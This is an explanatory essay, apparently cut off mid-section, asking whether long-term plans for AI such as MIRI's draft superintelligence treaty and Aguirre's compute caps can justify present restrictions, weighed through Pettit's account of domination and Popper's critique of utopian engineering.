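# Can a long-term plan for AI justify control today? Blueprints and incremental institutions compared

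## What does it mean for a future plan to justify control today?

Suppose a computer scientist finds an algorithm that greatly cuts the computing power needed to train a general-purpose AI model, and her government forbids her to publish it. The algorithm has hurt nobody, but the government argues that its spread would make it harder, years from now, to stop someone from building a machine that humanity cannot control.

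The researcher is hypothetical, but the rule comes from a real proposal. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty that would bar member states from sharing prohibited research, and its draft text lists "publishing" as a form of sharing. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

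Governments, companies and researchers have made many proposals for governing AI. Some start with a future, often one in which humanity survives or fails to survive the arrival of superintelligence (AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks), and work back to what people must do or stop doing now. Others start with an existing harm, such as a biased hiring tool, and change a rule or an office to address it. Restrictions based on a future are harder to justify, because people bear them now and any benefit would come later.

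A *blueprint* is a comprehensive design for future institutions, or for the whole path to them, that its designers use to decide what measures to take now. An *incremental institution* is a rule or body that people set up to address a problem they can already observe, and revise as they see the results. A *present control* is any restriction, monitoring requirement, or grant of power to an authority that binds people today under either kind of scheme.

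Blueprints and incremental institutions differ in how people decide the next step, not in how strict or fast the controls are. Small steps are incremental only if the people taking them let the result of one step decide what the next will be, or whether to take another at all. The draft treaty has a staged version that begins with transparency measures and builds up to a full halt, but it is still a blueprint because the last stage determines the earlier ones. Strict controls can also exist without a long-term plan. Scher and colleagues, looking for precedents, note that American slaughterhouses may not operate unless a federal inspector is on site, a rule that addresses the ordinary danger of bad meat and does not depend on a theory of the coming century.

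### Distance, breadth and aim

Plans differ in how far ahead they extend, how much they cover, and what kind of goal they set, though people who argue about long-term plans often use "long-term", "sweeping" and "utopian" interchangeably. Rules for burying nuclear waste extend thousands of years ahead but apply to one industry. Wartime rationing covers most of what people buy, but only until the war ends. A plan of any length or breadth may describe a good society for people to build, or it may aim only to prevent one disaster.

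The draft treaty is meant to last for decades and would apply in every country, but it covers one technology and aims to avoid extinction without prescribing a way of life. That aim can expand, though. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders may also want to address unemployment and the concentration of power before they lift the restrictions. A plan with those conditions begins to specify what kind of society must exist before the restrictions end.

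Each feature raises a different objection. Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead a plan looks. A broader plan requires the planner to know more and changes more people's lives. A plan that pursues an ideal raises the question of whose ideal it is. A plan to avoid extinction largely escapes that objection, because most people want to survive even if they agree on little else. Karl Popper's case against utopian engineering applies most strongly to plans that are both broad and aimed at an ideal. Using it against a narrow plan to avoid one catastrophe would require further argument.

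### Three meanings of "ideal theory"

Political philosophers have long debated a related question under the name of ideal theory, which first describes a fully just society and then uses that description to guide reform. John Rawls set the terms of the debate in *A Theory of Justice*. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, showed that participants were using "ideal theory" in three senses and were often arguing about different things.

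In one sense, the debate is about compliance. Rawls developed his principles by assuming that everyone obeys them and that society is developed enough to carry them out. His critics ask what a person owes when others do not do their part, and Valentini's examples suggest that no single rule covers every case. A rich woman whose fellow citizens give nothing to the poor should probably give more than her fair share, because more money helps more people. A campaigner who already gives his fair share of five hours a week may owe no more than that, because the cause has too few campaigners for his extra hours to change much. A man may owe less than his share if protesting alone would free no prisoners and would only make him enemies.

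In another sense, the debate is about how far theories of justice should depend on facts. G. A. Cohen held that justice is a value independent of any facts about human beings. Rawls's theory assumes moderate scarcity and limited altruism. "Realists" such as Bernard Williams and Raymond Geuss want political philosophy to pay far more attention to power and conflict. Valentini uses an example to show the trade-off in taking such facts as given. If justice requires the wealthy to give away 60 per cent of their income, a theory that takes their selfishness as given might require only 1 per cent. The wealthy might actually give that much, but the theory would hide how far they fall short of what justice requires.

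The distinction that matters for plans about AI is between end-state and transitional theory. End-state theory describes the arrangement we should ultimately aim for, while transitional theory looks for improvements on the present and need not settle what the best possible arrangement would be. Rawls thought that transitional theory depends on end-state theory, because reform without an ideal "lacks an objective, an aim". Amartya Sen disagreed. He argued that we can know a world without racial discrimination is more just than a world with it, all else equal, without knowing anything about perfect justice. He added that a picture of perfect justice would not give us a way to measure how far any actual society is from it. A. John Simmons replied that, if reform is like climbing mountains, the relative height of two lower peaks settles which one to climb only if both lie on equally feasible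 paths to the highest peak.

That dispute resembles the researcher's case, in which a claim about the long-term goal is supposed to justify a step today. The disagreements over compliance and facts recur there, as questions about whether every state would obey a worldwide ban and whether its designers understand how states behave. The comparison is imperfect because Sen and Simmons were arguing about perfect justice, while many AI plans are meant only to prevent a catastrophe. People can avoid a catastrophe without knowing what the ideal outcome would be, though they do need to know what would lead to the catastrophe.

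Valentini also points to limits on the path itself, which she thought philosophers had barely explored. Some steps are not feasible, and others are too harmful to be morally justified. If the quick route to a just order requires a civil war, Allen Buchanan would say that the route is not "morally accessible". The same reasoning can support the long view, because a small improvement now may not be worth making if it prevents a larger one later.

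### The kindly master

Philosophers disagree about what a control imposed today takes from people. On one view, it takes their freedom only when somebody actually interferes with them. The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit defends an older view. In Persuasion's interview *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, he describes the Romans' example of a slave whose master is gentle and so easy to fool that the slave does more or less as he likes. The master never interferes, but the Romans still considered the slave unfree because he did as he liked only by permission. Pettit finds the same complaint in the American colonies in the 1760s, when the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act but declared at the same time that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished.

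In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes in a choice by removing an option, replacing it (by attaching a penalty, for example), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates someone by having the power to interfere at will, or more or less at will, whether or not the agent ever uses it. "At will" means that nothing checks the power, and implies no judgement about how the holder behaves. Such a power is a serious wrong only if it reaches what Pettit calls the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society, such as speaking, moving house or making contracts. People have enough security in those choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

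A ban on publishing interferes with a researcher, but it doesn't necessarily dominate her. If a legislature has fixed the list of forbidden topics in public, and courts can review it and voters can change it, she has lost an option, but nobody dominates her. An official who can add her colleague's topic to the list tomorrow without giving a reason dominates him, even though nobody has interfered with his work.

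Pettit also distinguishes present power from possible future power. If someone already holds unchecked power over you, it is possible *for* them to interfere, and you have a complaint now, however unlikely they are to act. If it is merely possible *that* someone will one day acquire such power, you have reason for concern only in proportion to the likelihood. Advocates of strict control over AI often say they are preventing a future tyranny. Scher and colleagues, for instance, fear that superintelligence built under present conditions would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. On Pettit's account, how much that danger matters depends on how probable it is, while an unchecked agency that governments created to prevent it would dominate people from its first day. Even so, a likely and permanent future tyranny could well be worse than a mild and temporary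 one today.

Illegitimacy also differs from domination. A legitimate authority has the standing to make binding decisions, whatever their quality. An employer who can fire workers for speaking out at election time dominates them without claiming to govern anybody. A clerk in an occupying army who can only stamp forms by a fixed rule has no right to his post, but he has hardly any discretion with which to dominate anyone. The two ideas are closer in the case of states. Every state interferes with its citizens by taxing and punishing them, so Pettit asks how it could do so without dominating them. He answers that citizens must be free to leave, that judges independent of the government must make it treat like cases alike, and that the people must be able to choose their lawmakers and contest their laws. He adds that someone who loses by a decision, such as a woman who finds that the state will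 build a prison in her backyard, should have good reason to call it "tough luck", meaning that the system, working properly, would have produced the same decision even if no official had borne her any ill will.

Niko Kolodny objects that this account makes domination inescapable, because any group of people could in principle band together against anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the usual republican reply. Students who could in theory chase a professor off campus do not dominate him, since none of them can count on the others to join in. Diners in an upscale restaurant do dominate a homeless man who has come in to use the toilet, because each knows the rest would help throw him out. The entry also reports a dispute over whether only agents can dominate. Some theorists think markets or social norms can too, and the entry mentions warehouse workers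 whose hours an algorithm cuts when they miss its targets.

Kolodny thinks the deeper wrong is ranking as another person's inferior. As Pettit reads him, a husband with legal power over his wife can remove that wrong through goodwill alone. Pettit himself thinks she remains dominated despite her husband's goodwill. This disagreement matters for AI plans because their designers often have good intentions.

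### Five premises

Anyone who says that a future outcome justifies a control today is making an argument, and the argument needs five premises.

1. The future outcome matters enough to call for a serious sacrifice.
2. The outcome depends on the control, and nothing milder would keep it within reach.
3. The control would work, given how people, firms and states actually behave.
4. Its cost to people now is proportionate, and it breaches no right that should hold regardless of the benefit.
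5. Those who hold the power will stay answerable for it, and will give it up when its purpose ends.

Whether a control is needed and whether it would succeed are separate questions. A ban on publishing might be necessary but fail because a laboratory in another country ignores it, or it might succeed but be unnecessary because a limit on computing hardware would have worked just as well. Scher and colleagues argue that a hardware limit would not be enough, since AI also improves through better algorithms. They call their case for restricting research primarily descriptive, meaning that anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence must stop this research. If they are right, the restriction is needed, but whether governments may impose it depends on the other premises.

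The premise about the burdens of control treats proportionality separately from rights that hold regardless of the stakes, because higher stakes affect the two differently. Proportionality weighs burdens against benefits, so a large enough benefit will outweigh almost any burden. Suppose a ban lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a thousand. If we count only the eight billion or so people now alive, the expected saving is eight million lives, and if we also count future generations, the figure has no obvious limit. A right that holds regardless is not weighed against benefits, however large they are. Much of the disagreement about long-term plans is about whether the freedom to publish one's research is such a right, and whether any right keeps its force when the alternative might be extinction.

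Domination bears on the premise about power. A promise to behave well cannot satisfy that premise, because the kindly master could make the same promise. Pettit distinguishes limits that officials choose to respect from limits that a constitution forces on them, and only the forced kind protects people when the officials change. A halt that lasts for decades will come under the control of people its designers never met.

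The argument needs all five premises, so someone who is moderately confident in each should be much less confident in the whole. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent. The premises are not really independent, and a defender can reply that a one-in-three chance is enough to act on when extinction is at stake. The defender would then also have to show that the control is proportionate to the risk.

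An incremental measure has to meet the same five conditions. Its advocates have an advantage in evidence, because the harm has already happened and they can check after a year or two whether the rule reduced it. This advantage is smaller for the other conditions. People can observe a harm without knowing whether a milder rule would have worked or whether the rule respects everybody's rights, and officials with a modest purpose can still be unaccountable. Pettit's employer has power over what his workers say without any vision of the future. Similarly, if a government founds a licensing office after a single accident and the head of the office can reject applicants without giving reasons, that official has arbitrary power over every applicant.

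## What do current long-term plans for AI ask people to accept now?

The ban on sharing research that would keep the computer scientist from publishing is a small part of a fifteen-article treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote the treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and published it in November 2025. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of superintelligence wiping out humanity is unacceptable, though they do not claim to know that it will happen. Their reason is that governments already insist on strict precautions against accidents, such as those at nuclear plants, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. In their view, licensing AI companies would not be enough, because regulators, like the companies, do not know how to make superintelligence safe.

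### A ceiling on training

Training an AI model means running a huge number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) on specialised chips to adjust the model until it performs well. Member states would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission, and anyone could do smaller runs without telling the authorities.

The ban would cover work that was already common when Scher and colleagues proposed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, partly because companies have released many of them for public download and no government could recall the copies. Governments could still prevent major retraining, so the draft separately limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations.

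A company that wanted to train a model in the middle band would have to submit all its code and an estimate of how much computing the training would use, and let the treaty's technical staff examine its data under supervision. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The company could use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical staff could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. The staff could also exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. Without an exemption, member states would presume that anyone who broke the limits was trying to build superintelligence, even if the model was meant only to translate documents.

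Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They instead propose limiting the computing used to train models, with a safety margin below the level at which they expect danger.

### Finding the chips

A limit on training achieves little if people can train in secret. Member states would therefore have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia chips for data centres) and place it under monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, from May 2026, compares them to the computing cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. This threshold applies to each cluster, not to the total number of chips a person or country owns, but the treaty would forbid owners to link small clusters or move chips between sites to escape monitoring.

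The number 16 comes partly from calculating how long that many H100s would take to reach two thresholds. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. People with unmonitored chips could easily reach the lower threshold, but few would wait long enough to reach the upper one.

Owners would keep their property. Large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors and cameras inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

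Finding the clusters would be harder. Intelligence agencies can probably spot a site with 10,000 chips from satellite pictures or electricity use, but Scher and colleagues expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips. They suggest looking for small clusters by checking sales records, inspecting premises, posing as buyers or sellers of chips, and encouraging whistleblowers. Officials could also interview people who build and service data centres, including cooling technicians.

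### Why a limit on computing leads to a limit on research

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so a fixed ceiling on computing limits ability less each year. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and others that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, if a model needs *C* operations today, an equally capable one will need *C* ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years. A model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²⁴ ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10²², after four years. The table continues the calculation for someone with 16 unmonitored H100s.

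| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 18 minutes |

The problem arises well before ten years, which is a long time to extend any trend. A little after four years, developers could reproduce a model that is over today's ceiling without needing permission. Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips that people may own unmonitored. To keep pace, they would have to cut the limit of 16 chips by the same factor of 81, to about a fifth of one H100. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the limit would then apply to ordinary people's PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think doing so would be wrong. They would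 rather restrict the comparatively few people who can improve the algorithms.

They also worry that AI might progress suddenly, with little warning. By the same 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Someone might also discover a way of building AI that hardly needs specialised chips.

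Scher and colleagues set the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations below the level they consider dangerous today, but they fear what the same amount of computing will produce later. After four years at the threefold rate, a run just under the ceiling would match one of about 8 × 10²⁵ operations today, eight times the 10²⁵ mark that GPT-4 was the first model to pass. But that rate comes from a period when companies were free to run larger and larger experiments. If better algorithms depend on large experiments, the ceiling would itself slow progress by an unknown amount, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

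### What researchers would face

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they hope to keep the restrictions narrow. The restricted topics would include better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Scientists could still use AI to diagnose disease or discover drugs. A division of the treaty's technical body would sort the restricted work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, supervise, teach or publish.

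In an emergency, the head of the technical body could extend that boundary immediately, for up to thirty days, before the treaty's governing council had to approve the change. This kind of discretion concerns Pettit, although the time limit and the council's veto partly check it.

Governments would also keep track of people. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists who once worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring fields, monitor where they are employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A scientist's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. By the proposal's estimates, the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. The wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences and around a million working for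 the main chip companies.

Scher and colleagues suggest incentives as well as penalties, and point to a centre founded in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work. The penalties could be severe. In a footnote, they invite governments to consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent in American law. Under that act, information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the start even if a private citizen works it out. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether that rule violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled the question.

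### Who decides, and who must obey

The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and could later admit other countries. Treaty members outside the council could attend reviews and recommend amendments, but the council could amend the treaty without their consent. Surprise inspections would also need the council's approval, so either founder could block an inspection on its own territory, and the other would have to rely on its own intelligence services.

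Another version of the plan, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same limits on training and chips but gives each country one vote in a general conference. Ten of the fifteen seats on its council are elective, and the council takes most decisions by majority. A start-up in Brazil would face the same limits under either draft, but Brazil's government would have a formal vote only under this one. The danger alone therefore does not determine who should hold the power, and people who accept the limits can still reject rule by two governments.

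Members would normally not sell AI chips to countries that refused to join the treaty, and could impose sanctions on any country or group that tried to build superintelligence. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project's computers or destroy its data centres by force, with a public statement of its reasons. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters first, and members could still attack it if it resumed forbidden work. Scher and colleagues spell out these threats because they think threats deter better when everyone understands them. The council would review each attack, though under the consensus rule the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

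### Decades of restriction, in stages

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift its restrictions once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, perhaps after researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but doubt that it would be enough. Even in five years, better algorithms would cut the computing needed for a given ability 243-fold, more than the hundredfold gap between the treaty's banned and monitored thresholds.

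They also argue that waiting would make the eventual controls harsher. They think existing models are not dangerous enough for governments to need to police their use, so controlling the training of new ones is enough. Once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to supervise its use as well, and by then there would be more chips in more places. This argument supports early action only for people who already accept that such models are likely to come.

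Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal people would go without useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and companies and investors would lose money. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse some of the powers it gives them, but believe the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny.

In the staged version, offered as only one possible sequence, the United States and China would first promise not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on targets such as power grids and hospitals, and begin tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and warn each other of large training runs. Only later would they negotiate and test limits, and then adopt the full treaty. The first two stages reduce the risk of misunderstanding and restrict nobody's research, so a government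 could take them without accepting the halt that is supposed to follow.

In its May 2026 summary, MIRI kept the same thresholds and still listed a lack of political will as a common objection. It replied that governments often lack the will for a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it.

### A higher ceiling and no research ban

The physicist Anthony Aguirre shares the fear of uncontrollable AI but would impose lighter controls. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre 2023, last revised March 2025) calls on governments to close the "gates" to superintelligence and to AGI, by which he means AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous. The essay's *How to not build AGI* lists the measures. The main one is a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the total computing that goes into a model's output, a thousand times higher than the treaty's ceiling on training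 and more than anyone had used to train a model when he wrote. A second cap would limit a system to 10²⁰ operations a second, very roughly the work of 100,000 H100 chips by his figures. Developers would have to report their computing to a regulator once a model passed 10²⁵ operations or a hundredth of the speed limit.

The lower the ceiling on computation, the more people governments have to watch. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a developer would need about 32 H100s to reach 10²⁴ operations within a year, and that many are easy to hide. Reaching 10²⁷ in a year would take about 32,000, and a site that large is visible to satellites. This helps explain why Keep the Future Human can promise limits without intrusive surveillance. Aguirre would rely on the few large companies that make AI chips to build controls into the chips. A chip could reveal its location, connect only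 to approved chips, or stop working unless an authority kept renewing its licence. He grants in a note that within a country this "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation".

The plan would affect developers below the caps mainly through the courts. Everyone responsible for producing a system that combined high intelligence, generality and autonomy would be liable for the harm it did, even without proof of fault, and some executives could face criminal charges. Developers could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could keep it under control. Governments would later add licensing, which would require developers of the most powerful models to guarantee safety before building them.

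Keep the Future Human contains no general ban on research into better algorithms, so its caps would become ineffective sooner. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to recognise images equally well fell 2.5-fold a year. He concedes that a cap would not be useful for very long if the most capable models followed the same pattern. At the threefold rate in the treaty proposal, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations now would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. His plan is meant to gain time, and he accepts that governments may have to tighten or replace the caps. A halt that has to last for decades is much harder to maintain without a research ban.

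### Avoiding a disaster or pursuing an ideal

The treaty aims mainly to avoid a catastrophe, so the objection to imposing somebody's ideal has little force against it. It does have an end goal, the safe introduction of superintelligence in the last of its six stages, which some people would never want. They could still support the restrictions, because the case for them depends on the danger of building superintelligence too soon, not on the benefits of building it later.

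The essay's caps are meant to prevent a loss of human control, but Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* also describes the society Aguirre would like to see. He suggests a basic income or a grant of assets for everyone, payments to people whose data trains AI, public funds that own shares in AI companies, and AI assistants that put their users' interests first. A reader could reject all of these and still support the caps. Aguirre would also strongly restrict the public release of powerful models, even those below the caps, because people can remove their safeguards. This restriction is meant to prevent harm and does not depend on his picture of a good society. He admits that his plan would delay cures for some diseases, and calls this a real drawback.

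*AI ideal governance* is the study of what institutions and norms should govern AI in a good future. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance, identified it as a field in a 2018 research agenda. Researchers in the field might ask, for example, what a private laboratory committed to safety would write into its constitution. Their work places no restrictions on anyone today.

Restrictions could come later, depending on which ideal people choose. In 2021 the World Economic Forum described several attractive economic futures with AI. A society that wants machines to take over only the dull work and leave people with fulfilling jobs has a reason to steer developers towards AI that works alongside people, while one that wants machines to do all the work has a reason to prepare a universal basic income. Defenders of ideal governance reply that people can revise an ideal as they learn, and that a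 design for institutions need not prescribe how anyone lives. Those replies are convincing while people are only discussing the ideal, but they would be harder to rely on once a government used it to decide which kinds of AI a company may build.

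## Why might aiming at an ideal future lead to domination?

A government that uses an ideal to decide what people may do has a reason to silence those who prefer a different ideal. The philosopher Karl Popper made this danger part of his case against "Utopian social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), which he wrote during the Second World War to try to explain where totalitarianism comes from.

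Popper gave a shorter version of the argument in *Utopia and Violence*, a talk in Brussels in June 1947. He starts from a line of reasoning that he admits is attractive. An action is rational if it is a good means to some end, so anyone who wants to act rationally in politics must first settle the ultimate end, by describing the best kind of state, and only then choose the steps towards it. This produces a blueprint of the ideal state and another of the historical path to it. Popper thought that people who reason this way will end up using violence, even if they hate it.

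### One end, held for generations

Science cannot determine which ultimate ends people should pursue. Popper's example was that a scientist cannot learn from any amount of physics whether he ought to build a plough, an aeroplane or an atomic bomb. Two men could agree on every fact and still want different societies because one loves violence and the other hates it. Popper concluded that rival ideals are partly like rival religions, and that a planner who cannot act until one ideal prevails must win over or crush the followers of the others.

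Disagreement about ends need not lead to domination. People settle such disagreements every day by voting or compromise, without proving anything, and Popper himself accepted that argument can help them decide. The pressure toward domination comes from the time an ideal society takes to build. The work takes generations and succeeds only if every government along the way keeps to the same end, so a decision that voters can reverse in five years is not enough.

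People change their minds, especially while their society is changing. Suppose a country decides that machines should do all the work, and spends twenty years closing training colleges and setting up a universal basic income. Its citizens then find that they would rather have had fulfilling jobs, but much of what they have built makes those jobs harder to bring back. Popper expected planners to prevent such changes of mind by spreading propaganda, suppressing criticism and even removing all memory of rival ideals. Critics are useful in ordinary politics because they point out mistakes, but here they threaten everything the planners have done so far.

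How far this applies depends on how much of the work serves only one ideal. A country that later wants a different kind of society loses little by having taught everyone to read, but a great deal by having moved its whole population into communes.

Long projects also outlive their leaders. In *We can work it out*, the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (2024) gives the example of London's Elizabeth line, a single 42-kilometre railway first proposed in 1919 and opened in 2022. Rebuilding a society would take far longer, and each new leader might tear down what the last one built. Alexander says that a utopian plan therefore needs a benevolent and skilful leader, equally good successors who keep to the plan, and enough knowledge of what people will want. He thinks knowledge is the real obstacle, because every society has to worry about the quality of its leaders, with or without such a plan.

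If leaders can silence anyone who threatens the plan, they dominate everybody, including people they never silence. Their benevolence does not change this, just as having a kindly master does not make Pettit's slave free. Popper was describing tyranny and violence, not domination in Pettit's sense, but his argument shows how well-meaning officials could come to want the kind of power Pettit objects to.

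### Mistakes that nobody can trace

Another objection would hold even if everybody shared the ideal. Suppose a government changes school funding, rent law and income tax in the same year, and child poverty rises. Nobody can tell which change was responsible, so nobody knows what to undo. Popper thought that larger changes have more unexpected effects and force planners to improvise, which he called "unplanned planning". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he also blamed the "human factor". People never behave quite as a design requires, and planners who are unwilling to revise it may try to change the people instead.

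Censorship makes these mistakes harder to correct. Officials who have frightened their critics into silence will not hear that a policy has failed until the damage is too large to hide.

Alexander finds a gap in this part of the argument. Popper wrote that we "cannot possess" the knowledge needed to replan a whole society, but his only reason was that we have too little experience of trying, which people might gain by trying. Alexander thinks Popper was right anyway, because Soviet planners tried and failed. They set the number of coffins from forecasts of deaths, so if the plan called for 1,000 in a district and only 800 people died, workers still had to make the other 200. Officials also judged factories by how much raw material they used, and by 1957 Khrushchev was complaining that sofas kept getting bigger and chandeliers were heavy enough to pull out of the ceiling.

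Those officials were trying to set the output of an entire economy, and a government that wants to limit one industry needs to know much less. The Soviet evidence is also hard to interpret. Alexander partly blames the paranoia of Soviet leaders, and it is difficult to say how much better the planning would have worked without it.

### Who pays and who benefits

People who live through the rebuilding of a society lose homes, work and freedoms, and if the plan succeeds, their great-grandchildren get the happiness. Popper held that no generation may be sacrificed for the sake of later ones, however much happiness is promised or however many generations would enjoy it. If people today should suffer for the next century, then by the same reasoning people in the next century should suffer for the one after, and nobody would ever enjoy the result.

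The argument about successive centuries fails when a single sacrifice is enough. If one generation builds sewers, its grandchildren will be healthier and will not have to give up as much themselves. Popper's rule also allows ordinary burdens, because it forbids using one generation's *misery* as a means to another's happiness. Hardly anyone would call a tax for a new railway misery, but a scientist having to abandon her life's work is a less clear case.

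### Piecemeal engineering

Popper recommended that governments look for the worst evils people suffer now and attack them directly, for instance by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income or building hospitals to fight disease. He called this piecemeal engineering. Reformers would still need blueprints, but only for single institutions such as unemployment insurance or arbitration courts. They would change one institution, watch what happened, adjust and try again, much as engineers improve a machine.

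Popper thought that people would agree on the worst evils far more easily than on an ideal, because victims can describe what is happening to them. A failed reform damages one institution, and the cause is fairly easy to find. Voters can also remove a bad government without bloodshed, which Popper considered the chief merit of democracy.

Popper's distinction is harder to apply than it looks. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he at first counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, partly because he still regarded the Russian revolution as a step forward. He later firmly opposed Soviet communism. If Popper could misclassify so sweeping a plan, other people can too. Planners may also sincerely believe that they are experimenting. Maurice Cornforth's *The Open Philosophy and the Open Society* (1968), a Marxist reply to Popper, describes Marxism as a scientific outlook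 that tests its policies. That description means little unless people outside the government are free to report that a test has failed.

Alexander objects that Popper offers only two choices, to reform one institution at a time or to rebuild everything. Some problems are so entangled that reformers do better to tackle them together. Franklin Roosevelt did this with the New Deal in the 1930s, and Clement Attlee's government did it in Britain after the Second World War. Both had a picture of the society they wanted, though not a detailed plan for all of it, and both had enthusiastic public support. Alexander adds that a society that makes only small improvements can get stuck at a point where no small change helps but a larger one would. The philosopher Gerald Gaus has modelled this problem.

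Popper could say that much of what these governments did fit his approach, since his list of suitable reforms included health and unemployment insurance. But they pursued large aims through many changes at once, and did so without becoming tyrannies. Voters could remove them, and British voters removed Attlee in 1951. Their example suggests that the size of an aim matters less than whether its supporters can accept losing an election. People are most likely to dominate others when they believe that everything depends on keeping their opponents out of power.

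### The claim to know where history is going

Popper also attacked what he called *historicism*, the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed destination and that social scientists can discover those laws. Historicism doesn't require a blueprint. Marx, for example, refused to design a socialist society because he thought history would produce one. But the two often go together, because people who think they know the destination are tempted to hurry everyone towards it.

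Popper had two main arguments against historicism. First, nobody can predict the course of history, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow. Second, historicists mistake trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them, for laws of nature, which hold without exception. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because the solar system, unlike a society, is isolated and repeats itself.

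The argument from knowledge rules out less than Popper claimed. Nobody today can write down a theorem that mathematicians will first prove in 2030, but we can safely predict that they will prove some. The argument gives equally good reason to doubt anyone who is certain that a particular discovery will come by a particular date and anyone who is certain that it won't.

Popper thought that prophecy does harm even when it is wrong. In The Open Society he argued that people who call an event inevitable are in effect campaigning for it, and so make it more likely. Their listeners may also stop resisting because resistance seems pointless.

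### Superintelligence as a prophecy

Some critics make a similar charge against people who warn about superintelligence. In the Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, calls the prophecy of superintelligence a strategy for power. He argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, and that these warnings make them look like indispensable guardians who need huge sums of money and little regulation.

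In his account, the prediction then becomes partly self-fulfilling. For decades forecasters have placed human-level AI about five to twenty years away, which is soon enough to justify investment now but too distant for anyone to be held accountable for the forecast. Investors fund the companies that promise it, researchers go where the funding is, and other kinds of AI go unfunded. Meanwhile, governments pay less attention to people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements are tracked by software. Democratic debate also starts to seem optional if extinction is at stake.

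O'Sullivan's main evidence about motives comes from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned, while most of the directors who had removed him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that the real concern was profit. That would not settle whether the warnings about AI are true, because people can profit from a real danger. The episode does show that a board with a public mission could not control the company against its staff and its main investor.

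O'Sullivan's account of motives also fits company leaders better than it fits Scher and colleagues, whose treaty would ban the training runs those companies depend on. He objects above all to letting a small group of technologists decide, and does not oppose every control based on a future danger. He suggests that developers could be required to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous AI research.

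Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for the same sense of inevitability across the whole debate. They analysed one manifesto-like text from each of three camps. MIRI's *The Problem* represents those who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents those who want to speed AI up. The *Research Philosophy* of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents scholars concerned with present injustice. The study compared how the texts describe the future, social groups and values, the role of science, and how much people can still change the outcome.

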